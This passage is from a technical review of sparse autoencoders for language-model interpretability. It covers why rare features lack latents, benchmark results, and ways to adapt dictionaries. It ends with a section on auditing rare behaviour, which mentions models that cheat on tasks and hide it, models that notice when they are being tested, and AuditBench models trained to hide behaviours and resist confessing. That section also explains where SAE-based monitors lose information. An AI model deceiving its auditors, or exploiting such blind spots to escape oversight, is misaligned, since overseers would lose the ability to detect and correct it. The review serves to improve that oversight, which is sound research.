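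*Mind the Tail* (2026) found similar transfer when using SAEs to choose training images for classifiers. On two bird image datasets, an SAE trained on ImageNet-1K did about as well as SAEs trained on the target data. The shift is mild, since ImageNet-1K already contains dozens of bird species. The comparison was again based on task performance.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) compared the original Gemma Scope SAEs with copies trained further on text from the detection task. They applied both versions to activations from four layers of Gemma 2 2B. The detector took each latent's maximum activation across a document's tokens, and a logistic regression used these values to classify the document as human- or AI-written.

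| Test set and latents used | Original SAEs, F1 | Tuned SAEs, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAID, all latents | 92.3 | 91.8 |
| COLING test set, all latents | 88.9 | 92.2 |
| RAID, well-described latents only | 89.8 | 91.7 |
| COLING test set, well-described latents only | 80.9 | 92.2 |

The original SAEs match the tuned ones on RAID when the detector can use every latent, but they do worse on the COLING test set. When detectors wrongly flag 5% of the human texts in that set, the detector using the original SAEs catches 81.8% of AI texts, compared with 89.1% for the detector using the tuned ones.

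Because the detector takes the highest value in each document, it tolerates bad reconstructions. A useful latent has to fire at only one token, whatever the error at the others. Detection scores can therefore be equal even when per-token error differs greatly, and Dugan and colleagues don't compare per-token error.

The well-described latents are those whose automatically written descriptions best predict where they activate. When the detector uses only these latents, its score on the COLING test set falls by eight points with the original SAEs but does not fall with the tuned SAEs. Some of the original SAEs' useful information about this text therefore seems to be in latents that are hard to describe. A classifier trained on labelled examples can still use those latents, but a person reading the descriptions would probably miss much of what they detect.

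## Why infrequent features are left out of the dictionary

A language model probably represents far more features than any dictionary has latents, so training has to leave some out. Because training minimises average error, it tends to leave out features that occur on very few tokens. A rare feature could still occur on a common token, such as the word "transfer" in a plan to launder money.

### What a latent is worth to the average

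Suppose a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens and, where present, accounts for a share $a$ of the activation's squared distance from the mean. Suppose also that its direction is at right angles to everything else in the activation. Without a latent for it, the dictionary loses the share $a$ at each of those tokens. A latent that captured it perfectly would lower the mean relative error by

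$$\Delta = p\,a.$$

Compare two invented features. One occurs on one token in ten million and accounts for 20% of the squared length there. The other occurs on 1% of tokens and accounts for 0.1%. Their latents would lower the average by

$$10^{-7} \times 0.20 = 2 \times 10^{-8} \quad \text{and} \quad 10^{-2} \times 0.001 = 10^{-5}.$$

The second latent is worth 500 times as much overall, although losing the first feature does 200 times as much damage to the reconstruction at any token where it occurs.

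The actual training loss also penalizes active latents. If each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss and the feature has strength $s$ when present, a new latent lowers the average loss by $p\,(s^2 - \lambda)$. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but the new latent displaces another whenever it fires, so the gain is smaller by whatever the displaced latent contributed. Since $p$ multiplies both terms, whether the sparsity penalty excludes a feature depends on the feature's strength rather than its frequency. With unlimited latents, every feature with $s^2 > \lambda$ would be worth including, so rare features are left out because the number of latents is limited.

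*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as this kind of allocation problem. In its simplest case, all features have the same strength and lie at right angles to each other, and each latent responds to only one feature. The best use of $N$ latents is then to give one to each of the $N$ most frequent features. If strengths differ, the latents should go to the features with the highest $p\,(s^2 - \lambda)$ instead. Real features overlap, so this ranking is only approximate.

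Rare features face more competition for latents if some common features are not single directions. A feature such as the day of the week might trace out a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more latents, each for a smaller arc. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on a circle and found that the circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. They then simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most frequent feature took up extra latents in this way. In the worst case, the dictionary found 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in real models. When they let the length of the vectors vary as well as the direction, the loss levelled off early and the problem largely disappeared.

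### How common a concept must be to get a latent

The best measurement of the frequency effect in a large model comes from Anthropic, which in 2024 trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a concept had a latent, the researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept's name and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then described what those latents respond to, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

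Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They repeated the test with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Common names almost always had a latent, and very rare ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was similar in all four categories. In all three SAEs, this threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fire. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest SAE ever fire, so its threshold was a little below one token in 12 million.

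By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of roughly a billion working latents. If the rule extends to smaller dictionaries, one with 131,000 latents, as in *Gemma Scope*, would have an even chance of including a concept that occurs on about one token in 131,000. The feature on one token in ten million is about 76 times rarer. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from extrapolating the rule to a different model and a much smaller SAE.

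The test could miss a latent that ranked sixth, and it covers only concepts with a one-word name. The similar thresholds across categories suggest that names of things have similar strengths relative to the rest of the activation, in which case frequency alone would determine which of them get latents. A concept without a one-word name, such as an intention to mislead the user, may have a quite different relative strength.

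Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary divide up concepts that a smaller one already represents. The smallest of Anthropic's SAEs had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Yet the largest had no identifiable latent for about 40% of London boroughs. We'd expect this from $p\,a$ if distinguishing eleven kinds of reference to San Francisco reduces total error more than recognising a borough that few people write about.

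Anthropic trained its SAEs on data much like the model's own, so its results can't show whether the SAE's data or the model's data matters. A rare concept might lack a latent because the model itself represents it weakly. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) provide evidence in *Decoding Dark Matter* that the SAE's data matters. They further trained one copy of an SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B on general web text and another on web text about physics. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens whose probability it raises most. The physics copy's lists included many more of the rare tokens in a collection of physics papers. Both copies used the same language model, so the model already represented at least some of what the general copy lacked.

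### Learning from few examples

A feature also has to appear often enough for the SAE to learn its direction accurately. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Position* by training the same TopK SAE several times from different random starting points. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. They paired the latents of separate runs one to one and measured the cosine similarity of each pair's decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions.

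| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

At these rates, the rarest latents would have fired between about 50 and 1,200 times during training. Their similarity of 0.514 is still far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others would score about 0.15 in a space of this size. But the standard deviation in that group is 0.28, so some rare latents recur almost exactly and others hardly at all. A rare latent that doesn't recur may be an accident of one run and not match any feature. The table also covers only learned latents, so it omits any feature that every run missed.

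Song and colleagues also built artificial data with 800 features in ten equal groups, where the second group was half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on down to a tenth. They trained SAEs with only 80 latents on it. The number of latents that went to each group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents and the least common gets 1.5. Giving latents strictly to the most common features first would have left the rarer groups with none, so training seems to favour common features less than the theory predicts, though still more than proportionally.

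Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, explain why rare features are slow to learn. Each training step updates the decoder using an average over a batch of tokens, and a feature contributes to that average only on tokens where it is present. With plain gradient descent, an isolated feature present on one token in ten million therefore takes 100,000 times as many steps to learn as one present on 1% of tokens. Most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimiser that takes larger steps for parameters with small gradients. This narrows the gap, but in a simplified analysis Vafaii and colleagues find that the rarer feature still takes at least the square root of that ratio, or about 316 times as many steps.

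Methods for reviving unused latents could make this worse. One of the recipes that Vafaii and colleagues test on artificial data reassigns any latent that hasn't fired for 1,000 batches of 1,024 samples. On language-model activations, that rule would often discard a good latent for a very rare feature. A feature that occurs independently on one token in ten million is absent from about 90% of windows of that length.

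### Tests where the features are known

Without a complete list of the features in a real model, no one can count exactly how many a dictionary misses. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader "parent" feature is present. About 34 features are active in each sample.

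Their standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 latents, to imitate the shortage in real models. In his later benchmark study, Chanin assumes that these SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and treats the other 12,288 as outside the dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues instead trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, enough for every feature to have its own. They matched latents to features and scored how well each latent detected its feature in a million new samples. The table gives average F1 scores for the rarest quarter of features and for all features, and the number of latents that never fired. Each of the upper rows is an average of three runs.

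| SAE design | F1, rarest quarter | F1, all features | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 0.326 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 0.445 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 0.546 | 5,159 |
| ReLU | 0.524 | 0.641 | 149 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.824 | 0.783 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.585 | 0.683 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.729 | 0.849 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.846 | 0.835 | 495 |

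Matryoshka SAEs are trained so that the first few latents can roughly reconstruct the activation on their own. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. The natural-gradient method that Vafaii and colleagues propose scores 0.952 on the rarest quarter.

A shortage of latents can't fully explain the low scores. Half of the JumpReLU SAE's latents are dead, so it was effectively half its nominal size, but only a tenth of the BatchTopK SAE's latents are dead and it still does badly on rare features. The modified versions differ in several ways, including how they keep latents active, their learning rate and their sparsity, and each was run only once, so we can't tell which change helped most. The improvements are so large that the training recipe seems to matter at least as much as the design. Matching Pursuit detects the rarest quarter of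 features slightly better than the average feature, so features this rare can be learned.

But even the rarest features in this benchmark have a base frequency of at least one sample in 2,000. A feature at that frequency would occur about 100,000 times in 200 million training samples, while the feature on one token in ten million would occur about 20 times. The benchmark's features also have similar strengths, although their frequencies differ by a factor of up to 800. Their average values run from 4 to 5 in activations with an average length of 28, so each accounts for roughly 2% to 3% of the squared length. The results therefore provide little evidence about a feature that is extremely rare but very strong, the case where $p\,a$ and importance at the token disagree most.

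Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real features may not be single directions, and that nobody knows how many features to generate or how strongly to correlate them. The benchmark's samples are also independent, whereas a rare feature in real text may occur forty times in one document and not again for a hundred million tokens. The benchmark is more useful for finding designs that fail than for estimating how many features a successful design would miss in a real model.

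### Features that share a latent

A rare feature without its own latent can end up partly inside a common one. Suppose feature B occurs only when feature A does, in a fraction $q$ of A's appearances. They have equal strength and directions $u$ and $v$ at right angles. If a single latent with a fixed value has to serve both cases, its best decoder vector is

$$u + q\,v,$$

which loses a fraction $(1-q)^2$ of B's squared length whenever B is present. If B accompanies A 1% of the time, the dictionary loses 98% of it. If B accompanies A 90% of the time, the dictionary loses only 1%, so the reconstruction looks fine. In both cases the latent does not distinguish A alone from A with B.

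Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this kind of mixing "hedging" and argue that minimising squared error encourages it whenever the SAE has fewer latents than there are features. If they are right, the dictionary in the standard test may partly represent the 12,288 features left out of it, and some of its latents may mix more than one feature.

In SAE research, "absorption" usually means that specialised latents take over part of a general feature's role, which is close to the reverse of a common latent taking over a rare feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a general feature developing blind spots that specialised latents cover. For example, a latent for cities might not activate on "Paris" because the latent for Paris already includes the city direction. Using one latent instead of two gives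 the same reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty, so training can favour it. The city latent's failure to activate then adds nothing to the reconstruction error.

### A missing feature is different from a large error

A token can lose a feature completely and still have an ordinary reconstruction error. Losing a feature that carries 1% of the activation's squared length adds only about 0.01 to the relative error, for example raising it from 0.15 to 0.16. If errors on ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 0.08, as in the invented dictionary used earlier for rare tokens, the change is an eighth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, an evaluator would need to compare about 500 tokens known to contain the feature with a large sample of similar tokens without it. Someone searching for an unknown feature doesn't know which tokens contain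 it.

A much stronger missing feature might not stand out either. If it accounted for 20% of the squared length, leaving it out would raise the error from 0.15 to 0.35. That is just under the 99% quantile of 0.36 in the invented results table, so the token would not be among the worst 1%.

Other latents may also compensate for a missing one. Anthropic's researchers point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, even if it had no latent of its own. That combination preserves the meaning, but others may reproduce the vector without preserving the meaning. In the standard SynthSAEBench test, Matching Pursuit SAEs explain the most variance but recover the known features poorly, while Matryoshka SAEs recover them best but explain relatively little variance. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same number of features into fewer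 dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better but identified the features worse. These results are averages over all samples, but they show that a dictionary can lower its error by using latents for features that aren't present in the input.

A token can also be in the tail even if the dictionary isn't missing any feature that anyone could name. Sixty missing features that each carry 0.5% of the squared length would raise the error from 0.15 to 0.45, though none would be noticeable alone. A continuous feature can cause error even if several latents represent it. If eight evenly spaced directions cover a circle and only the nearest one is active, the reconstruction can lose up to 15% of that feature's squared length. Encoder mistakes and activations very close to the mean can also produce large relative errors.

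Testing for a particular feature shows more directly than reconstruction error whether the dictionary is missing it. On SynthSAEBench, a logistic regression trained on the raw activations detects the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE with 4,096 latents reaches about 0.88. An evaluator with labelled examples from a real model could train one such classifier on the activations and another on the reconstructions. If only the classifier trained on activations detects the feature, the dictionary has lost it, whatever the reconstruction error at those tokens. If both classifiers detect the feature but no single latent does, the feature is spread over several latents or mixed with other features.

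## Training and adapting dictionaries to reduce the worst errors

Researchers can adapt an existing SAE to text that it reconstructs badly, or train a new one differently. Adapting usually takes less compute, but it needs a sample of the difficult text, so it can't help with a domain that nobody has identified. Nearly all published results for both approaches are averages, not tail statistics.

### Refitting the decoder

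The cheapest remedy changes only the decoder. Lim and colleagues call their version the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, and it produced the refitted SAEs in the earlier comparison of unfamiliar domains. It uses about 2,048 activations from the new domain and takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 small, 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B and about 30 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B. There are two steps:

1. Find the $r$ directions that hold most of the new activations' squared length. Rotate the decoder's own $r$ main directions onto them, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least. The result is a new dictionary $\tilde W$.
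2. Keep the encoder's code $z_i$ for each new activation $x_i$, and find the decoder $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|x_i - W z_i - b\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{geom}}\|(I - \Pi_{\text{new}})W\|_F^2 + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\|W - \tilde W\|_F^2 .$$

The first term is the mean squared error. The other two penalise decoder directions that leave the new domain's main directions or move away from $\tilde W$. This problem has an exact solution, so the method needs no gradient training. The final decoder is a weighted mix of the results of the two steps.

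Lim and colleagues tested the steps separately on a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. On HaluEval, the change in GPT-2's loss was 0.0473 with the original transcoder, 0.0058 with the refit alone and 0.0014 with both steps.

The method may handle rare latents poorly. If a latent never fires in the sample, the first term contains no information about it, and the penalties set its decoder direction to the one in $\tilde W$. That direction lies within the span of the $r$ main directions, so whatever the latent encoded outside them is lost. In the Llama test, $r$ was 64, while the activations have 4,096 dimensions. A latent that fires independently on one token in 10,000 has an 81% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,048. The method could therefore lower the average error while raising it at tokens where rare latents fire, though this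 is inferred from the formula rather than measured. A simple precaution would be to keep the original direction for any latent that fires only a few times in the sample.

The main comparisons cover only unfamiliar text, so they don't show how the new decoder performs on ordinary text. But since the encoder is unchanged, a researcher can keep both decoders and use the original outside the new domain. The latents' labels need rechecking, because a latent with a new decoder direction can affect the model differently even though it fires on the same tokens.

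### Specialised SAEs

Muhamed and colleagues continue training all of a general SAE's weights on text about one subject, and call the result a Specialized SAE. This could require far fewer latents than enlarging a general dictionary to cover the same rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in ten million, always in physics text, and physics makes up a thousandth of the corpus. Within physics text, the concept occurs on one token in 10,000. If the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet holds, a physics dictionary would need roughly 10,000 working latents to have an even chance of including the concept, while a general dictionary would need roughly ten million.

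The method starts from a small seed of relevant text. For physics, the seed was 9,200 tokens from research papers. Muhamed and colleagues searched OpenWebText for similar passages, collected 13.9 million tokens, and trained an SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B on them for 1,000 steps. They compared several ways of searching:

- BM25 looks for passages that share words with the seed, and gives rare words more weight.
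- Dense retrieval compares embeddings, so a passage can match without sharing any words.
- TracIn reranks the passages that another method has found. It scores each by the dot product of two gradients of the SAE's loss, one computed on the passage and one on the seed. A high score means that a training step on the passage should also lower the loss on the seed.

They then spliced each SAE into the model and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on other physics papers. Training on reranked passages gave the best results, and dense retrieval was only slightly worse. BM25 alone did worse than both, and further training on unfiltered web text did worst. BM25 did much worse on physics questions and answers, which have a different format. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on papers but worsened them on questions and answers, which suggests that the SAE had learned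 the seed's format as well as its subject.

These results are averages. The evidence about rare concepts is the longer list of rare physics tokens mentioned earlier, which doesn't show that the specialised SAE reconstructs activations at those tokens more accurately.

The best-known result uses Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender perfectly predicted profession. They then removed SAE latents that carried gender information and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They had trained the specialised SAEs further on 8 million tokens from the Pile, retrieved using only five biographies. The table gives accuracy for the worst of the four groups.

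| Method | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% |
| General SAEs | 76.0% |
| Specialised SAEs | 88.5% |
| General SAEs, classifier retrained | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAEs, classifier retrained | 89.5% |

The reported 12.5% gain in worst-group accuracy is a rise of 12.5 percentage points, from 76.0% to 88.5%. It shrinks to half a point when the classifier is retrained after the latents are removed. Specialisation helped more when Muhamed and colleagues cut the general SAEs from 32,768 latents to 4,096. Worst-group accuracy was then 48.6% with the general SAEs and 78.8% with specialised versions of them. The gap remained large after retraining (57.1% against 88.5%).

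This is evidence that specialised SAEs separate gender from profession better, particularly when the dictionary is small. It doesn't show how they affect the tail of reconstruction error, because the worst group is a quarter of the test set and could have ordinary errors. The experiment also used labels from the balanced data to choose which latents to remove, and these wouldn't be available for an unlabelled problem.

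### The tilted loss

The Bias in Bios experiment used the ordinary averaged loss. Muhamed and colleagues also tested a loss that targets the worst errors directly, called tilted empirical risk minimisation. For a batch of $N$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, it is

$$\tilde L_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\Big).$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary mean. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Take nine losses of 0.1 and one of 0.9. Their mean is 0.18, while the tilted loss at $t = 5$ is

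$$\tfrac{1}{5}\log\big(0.9\,e^{0.5} + 0.1\,e^{4.5}\big) \approx 0.47 .$$

At $t = 50$ it is 0.85. In training, each example's gradient is weighted by $e^{tL_i}/\sum_j e^{tL_j}$. The bad example's weight rises from 10% under the ordinary mean to 86% at $t = 5$.

The most direct published evidence on the tail comes from a test of this loss on TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Muhamed and colleagues trained one SAE with the ordinary loss and another with $t = 10^9$, which in practice minimises the largest loss in each batch. Over 5 million tokens, the tilted SAE had a lower maximum error but a slightly higher mean error. Its error at rare tokens was also lower and less variable. They plot these results but don't give the values.

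The result is encouraging but narrow. The SAEs had only 64 latents, with 16 active per token, so they were hardly sparse. The stories use a limited vocabulary and contain little of the strange text that is common in a web corpus. Error quantiles would also have been more convincing than the maximum error.

Larger batches let the loss reach further into the tail of the error distribution. In a batch of 64 independent tokens, the worst typically lies near the 98.5% quantile, and a type of token that occurs once in a thousand appears in only 6% of batches. A batch of 4,096 contains about four such tokens. The effect of $t$ also depends on the scale of the loss, since multiplying every loss by 100 changes the weights in the same way as multiplying $t$ by 100. Because the loss uses squared error, not relative error, a strong tilt will favour activations with large norms unless they have been rescaled.

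On Gemma 2B, Muhamed and colleagues combined the tilted loss with retrieved physics text. Perplexity was about the same as with the ordinary loss when 85 to 100 latents were active, but worse outside that range. They also report that rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens promoted by the tilted SAEs' latents. But they scaled each curve to end at 1, so the plot shows the mix of tokens covered but not the number. For example, an SAE that covers 300 common tokens and 150 rare ones has a larger share of rare tokens (33%) than one that covers 600 and 200 (25%), even though it covers fewer rare tokens.

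They also argue that tilted training makes the codes shorter to describe, and so easier to interpret. In their numerical example, which has 900 common inputs and 100 rare ones, tilting raises the chance that a latent fires from 0.10 to 0.12 on common inputs and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 on rare inputs. They calculate that each common input needs 0.031 more bits per latent, and conclude that the total falls. The correct increase is 0.060 bits, so the common inputs need 54.3 more bits per latent and the rare ones 53.1 fewer, and the total rises slightly. The fall from 0.5 to 0.1 is also an assumption, so the example offers little support for the argument.

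The main risk is that the tilted loss gives extra weight to any example with high error, whether it contains an important rare concept or junk. Corrupted text, random strings and broken character encodings may all be hard to reconstruct. If the loss of 0.9 in the example came from a random string that no sparse code could represent, that string would keep getting most of the weight, while the other nine examples shared 14%. The SAE might also use latents to memorise such strings. It is unknown how many latents this would waste, so anyone using the loss should read the most heavily weighted examples during training and filter out the junk.

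### A second SAE for the remaining error

Further training can make an SAE forget what it knew. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the general SAE unchanged and training a small second one to predict its error. The second SAE receives the activation $x$, but its target is $x - \hat x$. Its output is then added to the first reconstruction:

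$$x \approx \hat x + \hat e .$$

It has 1,024 latents, of which about five are active per token. It has no decoder offset, so it adds nothing when none of its latents fires. Koriagin and colleagues trained one for each domain on a billion tokens. The table shows their reported explained variance converted to FVU.

| Model and domain | Domain, before | Domain, after | General text, before | General text, after |
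|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, chemistry | 0.429 | 0.284 | 0.281 | 0.283 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Russian | 0.545 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, UN debates | 0.307 | 0.226 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chemistry | 0.449 | 0.298 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Russian | 0.343 | 0.287 | 0.328 | 0.324 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UN debates | 0.332 | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.329 |

In Qwen, the second SAE halves the error on Russian and leaves the error on general text unchanged. Running all three of Qwen's additions together raises the FVU on Russian from 0.275 to 0.286, so they interfere with each other only a little.

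Other ways of adding the same knowledge have different costs. These are the results for Qwen on Russian:

| Method | FVU, Russian | Active latents, Russian | FVU, general text | Active latents, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.545 | 57 | 0.281 | 50 |
| Second SAE | 0.275 | 62 | 0.281 | 50 |
| 1,024 latents added to the original | 0.259 | 71 | 0.292 | 52 |
| Further training of the whole SAE | 0.171 | 50 | 0.483 | 66 |

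Further training gives by far the lowest error on Russian, but it ruins the SAE for general text. It may still be the best choice for someone who studies only Russian text. Specialised SAEs could have the same problem, though their training is much shorter, so keeping the general SAE for other text is sensible.

The second SAE must be trained on enough tokens. With fewer than 100 million, it reduced the explained variance on general text by up to 31%. With more than 200 million, the change was under 1%. A billion tokens of Russian are easy to find, but few rare subjects have that much text.

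These results are all averages within a domain. If Russian made up 0.1% of a corpus and most of its tokens were among the 0.1% with the largest errors, halving its average error would probably reduce the corpus's largest errors a lot. But the second SAE is also trained to minimise average error, so rare content within Russian could still have large errors.

Lim and colleagues compared several remedies on the same data. For GPT-2 small, the size of the change in loss after splicing was:

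| SAE | Newer web text | Financial filings | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0185 | 0.0089 | 0.0406 |
| Trained with the tilted loss | 0.0183 | 0.0145 | 0.0401 |
| Original with further training | 0.0015 | 0.0068 | 0.0218 |
| New SAE trained on the domain | 0.0375 | 0.0065 | 0.0300 |
| Second SAE added | 0.0120 | 0.0098 | 0.0448 |
| Refitted decoder | 0.0011 | 0.0037 | 0.0017 |

The refitted decoder does best on all three, and also for Pythia-1.4B, though by a smaller margin. The second SAE may look worse here than it should because it was trained on only 100 million tokens, a tenth of the number Koriagin and colleagues used. The tilted loss brings almost no improvement, but an average is the wrong measure for a method designed to reduce the worst errors.

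### Changes that require a new SAE

Training an SAE from scratch can take billions of tokens, and the options below differ mainly in how much training they add to that. None of them requires knowing the difficult domain in advance.

Letting the number of active latents vary by token adds almost no overhead, since it only requires a rule such as BatchTopK or JumpReLU. It should help at tokens that contain many familiar features, but it is less useful when the dictionary lacks the right features. For example, the original Qwen SAE, which can vary its number of active latents, used 50 per token on general text, 57 on Russian and 47 on chemistry. Chemistry got fewer latents than general text even though its FVU was higher (0.429 compared with 0.281), since an unfamiliar feature may not push any latent above its threshold.

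A per-token lookup table is aimed at the errors that come from token frequency. *Tokenized SAEs* adds a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\hat x_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_t + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(\text{token}_t).$$

The table reproduces the part of the activation that depends only on the current token, which leaves the latents free to represent context. Each vector in the table is initialized to the activation the model produces for that token on its own, so even a token that never appears in the SAE's training text has a reasonable starting vector.

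In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, *Tokenized SAEs* matched an ordinary SAE's reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. Across the layers tested, they also reached the ordinary SAE's final scores six to ten times faster during training. In Pythia-1.4B, the added loss, as a fraction of the clean loss, fell from 0.076 to 0.045 at layer 12, from 0.081 to 0.055 at layer 16 and from 0.155 to 0.121 at layer 20. The relative improvement shrinks with depth, from 41% to 22%, as we'd expect if later layers depend more on context. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so longer training could change the comparison.

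The table should reduce errors at rare tokens, but these scores are again averages, so they don't show whether it does. Repeating the measurement of error against token frequency would test this. The table can't supply a rare meaning of a common token, because it gives a token such as "transfer" the same vector in every sentence. It also takes a lot of memory, since GPT-2's 50,257 vectors of 768 numbers come to 38.6 million parameters, about twice as many as the SAE has.

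Training a larger dictionary takes the most compute of the options. It lowers the average error and includes rarer features, but large SAEs mostly have high error in the same contexts as small ones. More latents don't necessarily make the dictionary more useful either. Vafaii and colleagues tested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for how well they detect concepts and separate a concept's attributes. Scores for the standard designs largely levelled off between 16,000 and 524,000 latents, while scores for their own method kept improving. They attribute their method's gains to better inference and learning, including a rule that compensates for the slow learning of rare features.

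### Testing before and after on held-out documents

Someone who tries one of these remedies can measure its effect on the tail directly. They should first split the documents into three sets, one for adapting the SAE, one for choosing settings such as $t$, and one for a single final test. If the method retrieves training text, they also have to remove the test documents and near-copies of them from the corpus beforehand, because a search for similar text would probably find them.

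The final test should use new documents from the domain, documents on the same subject in a different format, and general text. The original and adapted SAEs should run on the same tokens, and their relative errors should be computed with the same mean activation. Extra training might help by itself, so the original SAE is also worth testing after an equal amount of further training on general text. If the adapted SAE uses more active latents, the original should be allowed the same number.

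An invented result shows what the averages could miss:

| Text | Relative error | Original | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New domain | Mean | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| New domain | 99% quantile | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| New domain | 99.9% quantile | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| General text | Mean | 0.120 | 0.121 |
| General text | 99.9% quantile | 0.70 | 0.85 |

This adaptation cuts the domain's average error by a third and barely changes the average on general text. But error on the domain's worst tokens falls only slightly, and error on the worst tokens in general text rises. Resampling whole documents would show whether these differences are larger than chance alone would produce.

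The evaluator should calculate error quantiles separately for each SAE over all tokens, rather than only tracking the original SAE's worst tokens, whose errors would tend to fall anyway. It is more informative to list the tokens that the original SAE reconstructed well but that are now in the tail, since the adaptation introduced these failures.

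## What poorly reconstructed tokens mean for auditing rare behaviour

Auditors look for behaviour that a language model's developers did not intend, such as cheating on a task and hiding it. SAEs show them some of what the model represents, including information that never appears in its output. At the tokens with the highest reconstruction error, the latents leave out much of the activation, so auditors need to know whether the behaviour tends to occur at those tokens.

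### The argument for worrying

The argument runs as follows:

1. The behaviour is rare, so ordinary testing may not show it.
2. SAEs tend to reconstruct rare inputs worse than common ones.
3. The tokens where the behaviour occurs therefore have unusually high error.
4. The part of the activation that the SAE loses at those tokens includes the information that would reveal the behaviour.
5. An auditor who reads only latents therefore sees least where it matters most.

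Some behaviour that auditors care about is rare in normal use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the test report released with the model, found signs that the model thought it was being tested in 7.6% of its turns in auditing scenarios. Such signs appeared in only seven of about 2,700 turns of internal coding work, or 0.3%. But other unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, appears in ordinary conversation.

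The evidence that rare inputs have higher error consists mostly of averages, and some specialised domains have lower error than ordinary text. Rare behaviour also doesn't require a rare input, since a model can cheat while writing ordinary Python.

No published study appears to have tested directly whether the behaviour occurs at high-error tokens. Such a study would compare the error at tokens where a model deceives or cheats with the error at similar tokens where it doesn't. Most of the materials for it exist. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training that makes it less likely to confess. The paper also uses an existing SAE for the same base model. A researcher could run that SAE on responses that display a model's hidden behaviour and on the same model's responses to similar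 prompts where the behaviour is absent. Using the same fine-tuned model for both sets matters because fine-tuning might raise the error on all its text.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives better evidence that SAEs can lose information an auditor needs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect harmful intent in user prompts. Probes on the original activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts absent from their training data. Probes that used a few SAE latents did clearly worse on those unfamiliar prompts, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some information useful for detecting harmful intent.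 But these are average scores for detecting a known concept, and they don't show that the failures came from tokens with especially high reconstruction error.

### What SAEs have found in audits

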